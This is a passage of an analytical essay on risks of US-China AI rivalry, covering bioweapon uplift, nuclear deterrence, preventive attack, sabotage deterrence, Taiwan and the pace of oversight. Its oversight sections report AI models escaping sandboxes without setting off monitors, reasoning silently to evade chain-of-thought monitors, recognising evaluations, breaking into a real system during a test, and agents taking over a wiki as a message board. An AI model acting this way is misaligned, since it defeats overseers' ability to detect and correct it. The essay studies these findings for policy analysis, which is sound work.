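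Experts have more to gain from AI, because they can tell good advice from bad and already know how to work in a laboratory. On a test of practical virology problems published in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 answered about 44 percent correctly, while trained virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialities. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and that 16 of roughly 300 designs worked. Designing a virus that would cause a human pandemic is much harder, and experts disagree about whether anyone could do it well. All these models are more than a year old, so the results probably understate what AI can do now.

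A large uplift from AI can still leave an attacker with a small chance of success. Suppose an attack takes five steps and a novice has a 20 percent chance of completing each, which makes the chance of completing all five about 0.03 percent. If AI raises the chance to 80 percent on the two steps that are mostly planning, the chance of completing all five rises sixteenfold, but only to about 0.5 percent. Assessors should therefore find out which steps an uplift figure covers. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and its attempts at biological weapons still failed.

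The number of groups that try matters as much as each group's chance of success. If 100 groups each have a 0.03 percent chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 3 percent. At 0.5 percent each, it is 39 percent. James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks it obvious that somebody among 8 billion people would use such a weapon if everybody could make one. He adds that terrorists have had serious difficulty producing and spreading an agent on a large scale, but that an agent that spreads by itself would remove much of that difficulty.

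#### A fear the two governments share

An infectious disease that starts in the United States or China soon reaches the other, so both countries gain if either stops a biological attack. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a section on biosecurity, and the Chinese safety framework published that September warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Fearon is slightly less worried about states than about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents. A state that uses a biological weapon risks retaliation and has to keep its own population from falling ill.

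Fearon compares this common interest to the one the United States and the Soviet Union found in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. But the same biological knowledge produces vaccines and medicines, so governments have strong reasons to let many people use it, and forbidden work is hard to spot. Distrust is another obstacle. The State Department has repeatedly questioned whether China complies with the international ban on biological weapons, and the two governments still dispute how Covid-19 began.

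Competition in openly released models makes the problem worse. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests and ban people who keep making them. Once the company publishes the model, nobody can recall it, and anyone can download a copy, remove the refusals with some further training and use it in private. Chinese companies publish many of their best models, partly to win users abroad, and American companies have released open models in response.

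OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, show how this competition can affect a safety decision. Before the release, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable in dangerous biology as it could. It found that this version was at most slightly better than existing open models, several of them Chinese, and this finding contributed to its decision to publish. That reasoning makes sense for a single release, but it doesn't limit the total increase in capability over many releases. If ten releases each beat the best existing open model by 5 percent, the last will be 63 percent better than the best open model before the first.

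Some developers would publish models even without a rival, because openness helps researchers and attracts customers. The race adds to the danger only when it leads a company to skip a test or publish something it would otherwise have kept private. The race also shortens the time between when a dangerous skill first appears in a private American model and when it appears in one that anyone can download. Governments could use that time to require companies that sell custom-made DNA to check every order and buyer, which would help no matter which model the buyer had used.

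### Nuclear forces that have to survive

*Second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being hit. A state with this capability is very dangerous to attack, even if its other forces are weak. The United States has 14 missile submarines, some of which are always hidden at sea, as well as bombers and about 400 missiles in silos. China has six missile submarines, a growing number of silos, and launchers that move by road. An enemy knows where the silos are, so submarines and mobile launchers matter most to retaliation.

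*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI could expose submarines and mobile missile launchers. Submarines leave faint traces of sound, heat and disturbed water, and AI might make the ocean "transparent" by combining readings from many sensors. It might also track mobile launchers through satellite images. Others fear that AI could perfect missile defence.

An attacker would need to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has six submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and its enemy can destroy each submarine with 95 percent probability and each launcher with 99 percent. The chance of destroying them all is

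*0.95⁶ × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.27*

The attacker therefore runs a 73 percent risk that at least one target survives and fires. To eliminate every target with 95 percent probability, it would need a success rate of 99.95 percent against each one. The formula assumes that failures are independent, which may be wrong. A breakthrough in tracking could reveal all the submarines at once, and a software error could ruin the whole attack.

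Missile defence faces the same difficulty. A system that stops 99 percent of warheads still has a 63 percent chance of letting through at least one warhead out of 100. But a first strike and a defence would be more effective together. If only five warheads survived the strike, a defence that stopped 90 percent of them would have a 59 percent chance of stopping all five. This combination has long worried Chinese strategists, because their arsenal is much smaller than the American one.

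#### Fearon's case for countermeasures

Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome these problems, because some limits don't depend on intelligence. An AI can't predict a coin toss it knows nothing about, so it couldn't predict the routes of a commander who chooses them at random. It also couldn't rehearse a disarming strike, because the attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps involving sensors, missiles and people, which no attacker could test together beforehand. Without that test, it couldn't know whether its estimate of success was reliable.

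The defender also has many cheap countermeasures. It can add decoys: if an attacker with 400 warheads faces 100 real launchers and 900 false ones and can't tell them apart, it will destroy about 40 of the real ones. The defender can isolate its nuclear command more thoroughly from outside networks. It can hide submarines in large lakes, where enemy vessels couldn't hunt them. It can also use weapons other than ordinary missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. If all missiles became useless, a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's country.

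Fearon doubts that reaching AGI first would let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where the stronger side could throw the weaker one. Nuclear weapons make war more like an auction in which states bid by accepting more risk, and the side that cares more can win.

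Rendall and colleagues report other scholars' reply that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that if AI could do anything physics allows, the only rational course would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing would make little sense, since nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power. He concedes that an AI able to control people's minds would defeat his countermeasures. His position is persuasive against claims that AGI would automatically bring victory, but weaker on timing. Decoys take months to build and submarines take years, and a government could feel exposed until they were ready. But the attacker also needs factories and time, and its preparations would give the defender some warning.

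### Why a mistaken fear is dangerous

A government that wrongly believes its rival can disarm it may act as if the belief were true. Suppose it counts its loss in a nuclear war as 100 if the enemy strikes first and 90 if it strikes first itself, with no loss if neither attacks. It should then strike only if it thinks an enemy attack is more than 90 percent likely. If it comes to believe that AI makes a first strike much more effective, cutting its loss from striking first to 60, it should strike once it thinks an attack is more than 60 percent likely. The enemy can make the same calculation. Even if the AI doesn't work, each side knows that the other now has more reason to strike, so each thinks an attack is more likely and comes closer to its own threshold for striking first.

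Something like this happened in the early 1980s, when the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, told its officers abroad to watch for signs of a surprise American nuclear attack. It also used a computer model that compared the two countries' strength to judge how tempted the United States would be to attack. The United States was not planning an attack, but when NATO rehearsed authorizing the use of nuclear weapons in November 1983, Soviet forces put some of their aircraft on alert.

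Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely, because leaders would rarely see enough to gain. He thinks war is more likely to come from a severe crisis that escalates because both sides are afraid. Some of his own countermeasures could add to that risk. A missile that accepts no signals after launch can't be hacked, but nobody can call it back. A bomb hidden in an enemy city might go off by accident, or its discovery could start the war it was meant to prevent. A state that fears losing its weapons may also prepare to launch them on warning of an attack, which would leave only minutes to decide. An assessor who accepts that countermeasures work should still estimate the danger they create.

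### The arithmetic of preventive attack

Unlike a *pre-emptive* attack, which answers one that seems about to come, a preventive attack may hit a rival that is doing nothing threatening yet. A simple calculation shows when it would seem worthwhile. Let full control of whatever the two states dispute be worth 1. If they are equally strong, a state that fights now has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5, minus the cost of the war. If it waits, its rival grows stronger and leaves it only 0.2. It attacks if

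*chance of winning now − cost of war > value of peace after the rival's rise*

| Situation | Attack now | Wait | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| War costs 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Attack |
| War turns nuclear and costs 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.2 | Wait |
| War costs 0.2, but there is only a 50 percent chance that the rival will rise | 0.3 | 0.35 | Wait |
| War costs 0.9, but the rival's rise would be a disaster worth −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 | Attack |

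Nuclear weapons therefore deter most preventive wars, but a government might still start one if it expects something even worse than nuclear war. Leaders are also less likely to attack when they doubt that the rival will rise. If the loss from war is 0.2, a leader has to be more than two thirds sure of that rise for an attack to be worthwhile.

Two states may fight even when a bargain would leave both better off, because the rising state can't make a believable promise about what it will do once it is stronger. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay Delaney wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests a partial remedy. The United States could write a rule into its AI's instructions that the AI must never help overthrow a foreign government. Delaney doubts that Washington would accept this limit, and Beijing would need some way to check that the rule was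 still there.

Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study, that the probability of a preventive war is low. Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430* the four things they think it depends on: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict will come anyway. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages that arrive quickly and last a long time. Warning leaders about the power of AI could therefore make them both more careful with the technology and more willing to attack a rival over it. Clark calls this a trap for people who advise governments.

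Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The state that already has AGI would have better means of attack and firmer evidence of what AGI can do, even though the state without it has more to fear. In the formula, suppose the leader has a 0.8 chance of winning a war now, would lose 0.2 by fighting it, and expects its share to fall to 0.5 when its rival catches up. War is then worth 0.6 to the leader, so attacking is better than waiting. Analysts who look only for a desperate Chinese attack on an American project would miss the possibility of an attack by the leader.

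History gives some support to their low estimate. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and some prominent Americans wanted to use that advantage against the Soviet Union before it ended, but no president did. In 1963 and 1964 American officials studied ways to destroy China's nuclear programme and sounded out Moscow about it, but they let China test its bomb. These are only two cases, and in both everybody understood the effects of the coming weapon.

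### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state could also stop a rival's project without going to war. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI. They think this threat could keep the peace, because each side would expect the other to wreck any attempt to break away. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state would start with spying and covert sabotage. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities.

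The scheme is partly a prediction and partly advice, and a person can accept one without the other. Its appeal is that sabotage does less harm than war, but it depends on whether sabotage works and whether it would escalate. In the earlier example, suppose sabotage brings a loss of 0.05 and has a 50 percent chance of keeping the balance at 0.5 instead of letting it fall to 0.2. It also carries some risk of a nuclear war, which would bring a loss of 0.9. Sabotage is then better than waiting if the risk of nuclear war is below 11 percent. If sabotage works only 20 percent of the time, that risk must be below about 1 percent.

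#### Red lines and visibility

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, find that mutual sabotage lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI progresses in small steps, and a state can take one after another without any of them seeming worth a fight. Hendrycks has proposed a clear limit, which a state would cross by running thousands of AIs that do AI research with no people involved. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja in AI Frontiers, distinguishes this from research in which AI only assists.

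In late 2026 that separation looks harder to police than it did when they proposed it. AI already does much of the work in leading laboratories, and there may never be a clear point at which assistance becomes autonomy. In a related objection, *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that a state may have very little time left to respond by the time it detects fully automated research. Hendrycks expects the process to take months, which would be enough time to respond.

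Outsiders can see data centres from space, but not what runs inside them. This is the problem named in the title of AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. An invented example shows how much it matters. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has crossed the line this year. Spies would report a real crossing 80 percent of the time and would report a false one 10 percent of the time. When a report arrives, the chance that it is correct is

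*(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30*

A government that responded to every such report with sabotage would usually be attacking a project that had stayed within the limit. Hendrycks and colleagues think states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because the threat is credible only if the state can already tell when a project has exceeded the limit.

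Delaney has since collected some good answers to these objections. A red line can deter even if nobody knows exactly where it is. Russian pilots don't know what would make NATO shoot at them, but they are more careful than they would be if NATO never shot. And a state that starts with minor sabotage shows its rival where the line is while both can still stop. These points make the scheme more plausible in a slow race than in a fast one, where each state would have little time to read the other's signals.

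#### Would sabotage work?

Abecassis thinks sabotage would delay a project but not stop it. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can go back to the last good one. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11 percent of the chips behind a 100-day training run, the run would take about 112 days. In policy exercises that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both down but stopped neither. These exercises are weak evidence because they depend on the assumptions of whoever writes them, but they suggest that sabotage could become a normal part of the race without ending it.

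The case for sabotage is stronger while most computing power sits in a few enormous buildings, which are easy to find and slow to replace. A saboteur also doesn't need to destroy everything. If American officials thought China had planted hidden instructions in the best American model, they might not dare to use it for military purposes. Hendrycks also counts stealing a model as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals. Theft is less likely to start a war than a missile strike, but it gives more people access to a dangerous system.

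A threat to sabotage also has to be believable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike would be even riskier, because the Chinese missiles known to reach data centres in the American interior are built to carry nuclear warheads, and the crews watching them approach couldn't tell whether the warheads were nuclear.

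#### One estimate, and how far to trust it

Delaney divides the scheme into three claims and estimates a probability for each. Delaney gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, Delaney gives about a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happened too, Delaney gives about a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance that all three claims hold is therefore about 25 percent.

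Putting the numbers in writing lets other people argue with them, but the result changes a lot if the estimates are wrong. It would be 11 percent if each estimate is 15 percentage points too high, and 48 percent if each is 15 points too low. Anyone convinced by Fearon would start well below 70 percent, unless they thought Chinese leaders would disagree with him. Delaney also helped write the earlier critique, so the two essays shouldn't count as independent judgements.

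The 25 percent estimate is for the whole scheme working, including the American retreat. The most dangerous outcome is that China sabotages the American project and the United States doesn't back down. On Delaney's figures, that has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 percent, if the United States tries to build superintelligence alone. This failure of deterrence needn't mean nuclear war, but it deserves as much attention as success.

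#### Should data centres be easy to attack?

The disagreement leads to opposite advice about data centres. The RAND study, whose later version is *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, suggests spreading them out, reinforcing them and backing them up so that an attack would achieve little. Supporters of MAIM want AI projects to remain vulnerable, because nobody could stop a project that was safe from sabotage. They would put data centres far from cities and military bases so that an attack would kill fewer people.

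A single building programme can't follow both arguments. Reinforced sites reduce the temptation to attack once they are finished, but a rival who sees them under construction may decide to attack before then. Vulnerable sites reassure a rival, but they also make an attack more likely if the rival misjudges the situation. The RAND approach seems safer if a single AI project is unlikely to bring a decisive advantage, and MAIM has a better case if one would. Whether a preventive attack is worth fearing also depends on how likely a project is to bring that advantage.

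*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller also recommend resilience. It would make a preventive attack less tempting, but neither side could easily show that its preparations were only defensive.

There is little sign so far that governments have accepted the logic of MAIM. Abecassis asked in 2025 why, apart from export controls, the threats and sabotage that MAIM predicts were not visible. Better evidence of acceptance would be a government naming a type of AI project it would attack, moving air defences to its data centres, or starting to put those data centres underground. An assessor who infers a high risk of attack only from the value of superintelligence is assuming that leaders value it as highly as the assessor does.

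### Taiwan

The AI race overlaps with a much older dispute over Taiwan. Beijing claims the island as its territory and hasn't ruled out taking it by force. Washington deliberately leaves unclear whether it would fight to defend the island. Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's, so a war there would interrupt the supply that the American lead depends on.

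This could make an attack more tempting to a China that feared being left behind. In an invented example, the United States has 10 units of computing power and adds 8 a year, 80 percent of them from Taiwan. China has 1 unit and adds 0.5 a year from its own factories. After two years of peace, the United States has 26 units and China has 2, a ratio of 13 to 1. If a war had closed Taiwan's factories at the start, the United States would have 13.2 units and the ratio would be 6.6 to 1. China would have roughly halved the American advantage but would still be far behind, after a war that might have turned nuclear. The example also leaves out the damage that the war would probably do to China's own chip production. The supply of chips by itself is therefore a poor reason for Beijing to invade, but it could affect the timing of an invasion that Beijing was considering for other reasons.

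China would also gain little by capturing the factories, which depend on foreign machines, parts and engineers and would probably stop working soon after an invasion. In 2021, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in a US Army journal that Taiwan should threaten to destroy the factories itself if China attacked. This is another form of deterrence by sabotage. The threat would work only if chips mattered a great deal to China's decision whether to attack.

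Some people hope that the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects the island from attack. American export controls weaken that protection, since a country that can't buy the best chips loses less if production stops. New factories in the United States may weaken it too, by making Washington less dependent on Taiwan. But those factories would also reduce what China could gain in the AI race by cutting off Taiwan's supply, so their overall effect on the risk of war is uncertain.

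AI could change how a war over Taiwan is fought as well as the motive for starting one. Fearon thinks better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an invasion. But he expects AI to favour defenders overall, because attackers have to expose themselves when they cross open ground, and crossing the strait would expose them even more. He recommends moving and hiding American and allied missiles to protect them, as is done with nuclear ones. In his auction, the outcome would depend heavily on which side cared more about Taiwan, and AI doesn't determine that.

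A war over Taiwan would also make attacks on AI projects more plausible. Delaney notes that sabotage on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting. Sabotage could also lead to a war over Taiwan, if an attack on a data centre raised tensions and one side then misread a military exercise near the island. An assessor has to keep these routes separate, or they may count the same war twice, once as a Taiwan war and once as a preventive attack on AI.

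Most of the danger over Taiwan would exist without AI, so an estimate of the race's risk should include only the danger the race adds. Chinese military writing that linked the date of an invasion to the AI balance, or American plans to destroy TSMC's factories, would be reasons to raise that estimate. China's claim to the island and its growing navy are not, since both would exist even if TSMC made no AI chips.

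## Comparing the speed of AI with the speed of oversight

Each government could reduce several of these dangers at home by having someone competent check AI models before they do harm. The usual objection is that AI moves too fast for institutions to keep up. People who say this often compare the months between new models with the years it takes to make a law. At its 2026 pace, for example, Anthropic would release about 22 top models in the time the European Union is taking to apply part of its AI Act.

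It is unfair to compare the time needed to pass a law with the time needed to release one model, because the law will cover every system sold after it takes effect, as a fire code covers many buildings. A fairer test is whether each kind of oversight meets its own deadline. Outside testers must finish before a model's release. People who review a company's safety claims must finish before a newer model makes their findings outdated. A legislature has longer, but its rules must take effect before the harm occurs and still fit the models that exist by then.

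### A timetable

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, Mythos 5 on 9 June and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on computer security, the company published its second risk report on 14 August, arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The report covered models as of 15 July. METR reviewed the section on misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend) on 20 October and the one on automated research on 5 November.

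The EU's AI Act is a good benchmark for slow lawmaking. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, with strict duties for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. An amendment moved the start of those duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took only eight months, so the EU can legislate fairly quickly, at least to postpone existing rules.

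| Step | Dates | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 | April to June 2026 | 9 weeks |
| Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 | June to November 2026 | 22 weeks |
| Outside testers' access before a release | 2025 | A few days to a few weeks |
| METR's two reviews, counted from the date the risk report covered | July to October and November 2026 | 14 and 16 weeks |
| Chinese rules on generative AI, from draft to effect | April to August 2023 | 4 months |
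| California's law on frontier AI, from first bill to effect | January 2025 to January 2026 | 12 months |
| EU duties for high-risk systems, from proposal to effect | April 2021 to December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| US-China alerts on AI incidents, from agreeing to talk to agreeing on the system | May to September 2026 | 4 months |

For reviews of safety claims, the timetable supports the claim that AI moves faster than oversight. Mythos 5's successor replaced it after 153 days. METR published its verdict on misalignment on day 133 and its verdict on automated research on day 149. In the second, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public learned this 16 weeks later, and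 four days after that Anthropic released Mythos 5.2.

The claim is weaker for lawmaking. China and California each put rules on advanced AI into force within about a year. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are an extreme case, because they cover many industries and depend on technical standards that weren't ready. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which were not in the original proposal, took effect in August 2025.

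The choice of start date can easily distort durations like these. METR's second review took 16 weeks, or 12 if counted from the publication of Anthropic's report, because Anthropic itself used the first month. A timetable should also show how long problems go unnoticed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real computer system during a security test. Anthropic found out in August while gathering transcripts for METR, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). No pre-release review could make up for a seven-month delay like this.

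### Who can stop a release

In the United States, the company that develops an AI model decides whether to release it. Government testing under the June 2026 order is voluntary, and no general federal law lets an agency block a model. California's law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't let the state stop a release.

Congress has been considering a stronger law called the Frontier Act. In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating. Under that draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, called this an enormously high bar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought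 the draft was stronger than the Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. He also thought it might be no better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

By 30 November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists what he wanted in it: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the most advanced models. But any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 lapses, and its supporters have to start again in the new Congress.

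Some independent evaluators already work inside AI companies. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic promised in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) not to veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). These evaluators can warn the public about a model but cannot block its release.

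The Chinese government can block the public release of a chatbot. A company must first pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but couldn't open it to everyone until the end of August, after the regulator approved it. The tests mostly concern the content of a model's answers. A technical standard from 2024 requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. A model could pass these tests and still be very good at hacking into power stations.

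Testing a model's answers also works poorly for AI agents, because an agent can take harmful actions while everything it writes looks harmless. Chinese officials know this, but TC260's report on the threats from agents is not binding.

American testers look for dangerous abilities but can't stop a release. Chinese regulators can stop one, but they mainly look for forbidden content. Both countries focus their checks on release, although a company can use a model internally for months before then. China's rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) did cover an unreleased model, listed as "Model 2", but only because Anthropic chose to include it.

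For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the AI agents they used internally. METR (2026) concluded that, for addressing misalignment, checking a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising than checking one model at release. Regular checks would also ease deadline pressure, since they don't have to finish before a launch.

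### How good the checks are

Faster reviews would help little if reviewers couldn't tell a safe model from a dangerous one. In its risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

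This agreement is worrying because it will expire as models improve. It also came from a fairly light review based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it asked for no redactions, and METR changed none of its own conclusions.

The measurements behind such reports are getting weaker too. By February, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous work. According to METR, the company then judged how well they could do AI research mainly from a survey of 16 employees. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these abilities are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is premature to talk of auditing companies' claims about loss of control, because there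 are no settled methods for measuring the risk and the companies don't make claims precise enough to check.

#### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would disqualify an auditor with such ties.

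The October agreement, which came a month later, partly addresses this, because evaluators who can publish without permission are harder to ignore. But comparing them to bank examiners is generous to Anthropic, which can ask its evaluators to leave, while a bank can't do that to its examiners. METR's remarks on Anthropic's monitoring show that it is at least willing to embarrass its host. It would be stronger evidence of independence if an evaluator's report made a company delay a model it wanted to release.

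#### The UK institute's findings on monitoring

Companies increasingly use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both, and flags anything that looks wrong. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) based partly on 25 expert interviews, predicted that this would get harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), which presents test results from the same institute, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

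According to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The previous record was 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't catch reasoning the model does without writing it down. Recent models are also better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

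In another experiment, the researchers told models to break out of a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. The monitor had access only to the models' actions. When Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it got out without setting off an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

It would be wrong to conclude that Mythos 5.2 escapes its monitors nearly half the time. The model refused in 64 percent of all runs, which the 45 percent leaves out, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of them:

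*0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 0.16*

The researchers had also switched off the model's safeguards and asked it to escape. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions. The threefold rise is still bad news, because monitoring is supposed to work even when a model doesn't refuse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a different test, in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which makes its good behaviour there less informative.

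Ordinary mistakes have probably weakened oversight as much as clever models have. Anthropic's August report disclosed that a filter meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic's first search for break-ins like the one in January covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a whole set of them. A second search covered 481 million and found nothing else as serious. Also in August, AISI, one of the world's best government testers, reported an accident in which agents with internet access acted against real people during one of its tests. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, the ones that mattered most, and resumed most of its work about eight weeks later, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

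### What rivalry does to oversight

The most common argument in Washington against new rules is that they would give China the lead. Safety-minded companies use versions of it too. Calvin criticized Anthropic for, among other things, saying that "you can't do safety from second place" and dropping a promise to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the comment better, but defended dropping the promise as necessary for flexibility.

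The argument is sometimes right, but anyone making it should estimate the delay. Suppose a law made American companies hold every new model for four weeks of tests. They could train the next model during those weeks, so each release would come four weeks later than otherwise, but the delay wouldn't accumulate. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Four weeks is between 8 and 15 percent of a lead that size.

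A rule that keeps a company from using a new model in its own research slows development more, because each model helps to build the next. Anthropic has begun an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable. Its three Mythos models came out 15 weeks apart on average, so the wait could delay development by up to 14 days in every 15 weeks. These delays would add up, and a rival could gain from them. People who warn that safety rules help China rarely specify which kind of rule they mean.

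China has also loosened its AI rules under competitive pressure. Its first draft of rules for generative AI, in April 2023, required everything a model produced to be true and accurate. The final version, three months later, required only effective measures to improve accuracy, added an exemption for models not offered to the public, and gave development equal weight with security. Chinese companies were then rushing to build competitors to ChatGPT. Rivalry is only part of the explanation, because a weak economy also gave Beijing reason to regulate them less strictly.

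Secrecy harms oversight in a different way. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers of METR's assessment of automated research could see the conclusions but had little means of checking them. METR was at least able to publish a list of the important evidence it wasn't free to discuss, so readers can see what is missing. Companies can also be slow to admit failures. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and says that OpenAI seems to have known for many months before it told anyone. Embarrassment explains the delay at least as well as fear of China does.

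#### The case that competition helps

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take much more interest in those practices. OpenAI made agreements with outside assessors a month after Anthropic did, which fits this pattern. Publicity helps too. Cotra notes that after a run of incidents in the summer, both companies reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Fear of Chinese theft also gives American companies a good reason to spend on security.

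Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting story but thinks the strategy pushes other companies to race towards superintelligence too. He also thinks Anthropic's standards are too low to count as the top, and that the company could set an example from second place.

Most of the evidence for the race to the top comes from American companies competing for the same employees and customers, and therefore has little bearing on competition between the United States and China. A Chinese engineer's choice between DeepSeek and Alibaba doesn't affect Anthropic's safety practices. Security is the exception, because companies improve it largely to keep out foreign spies. But better security protects a company's lead without showing whether its model is safe.

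### What one company's delay can achieve

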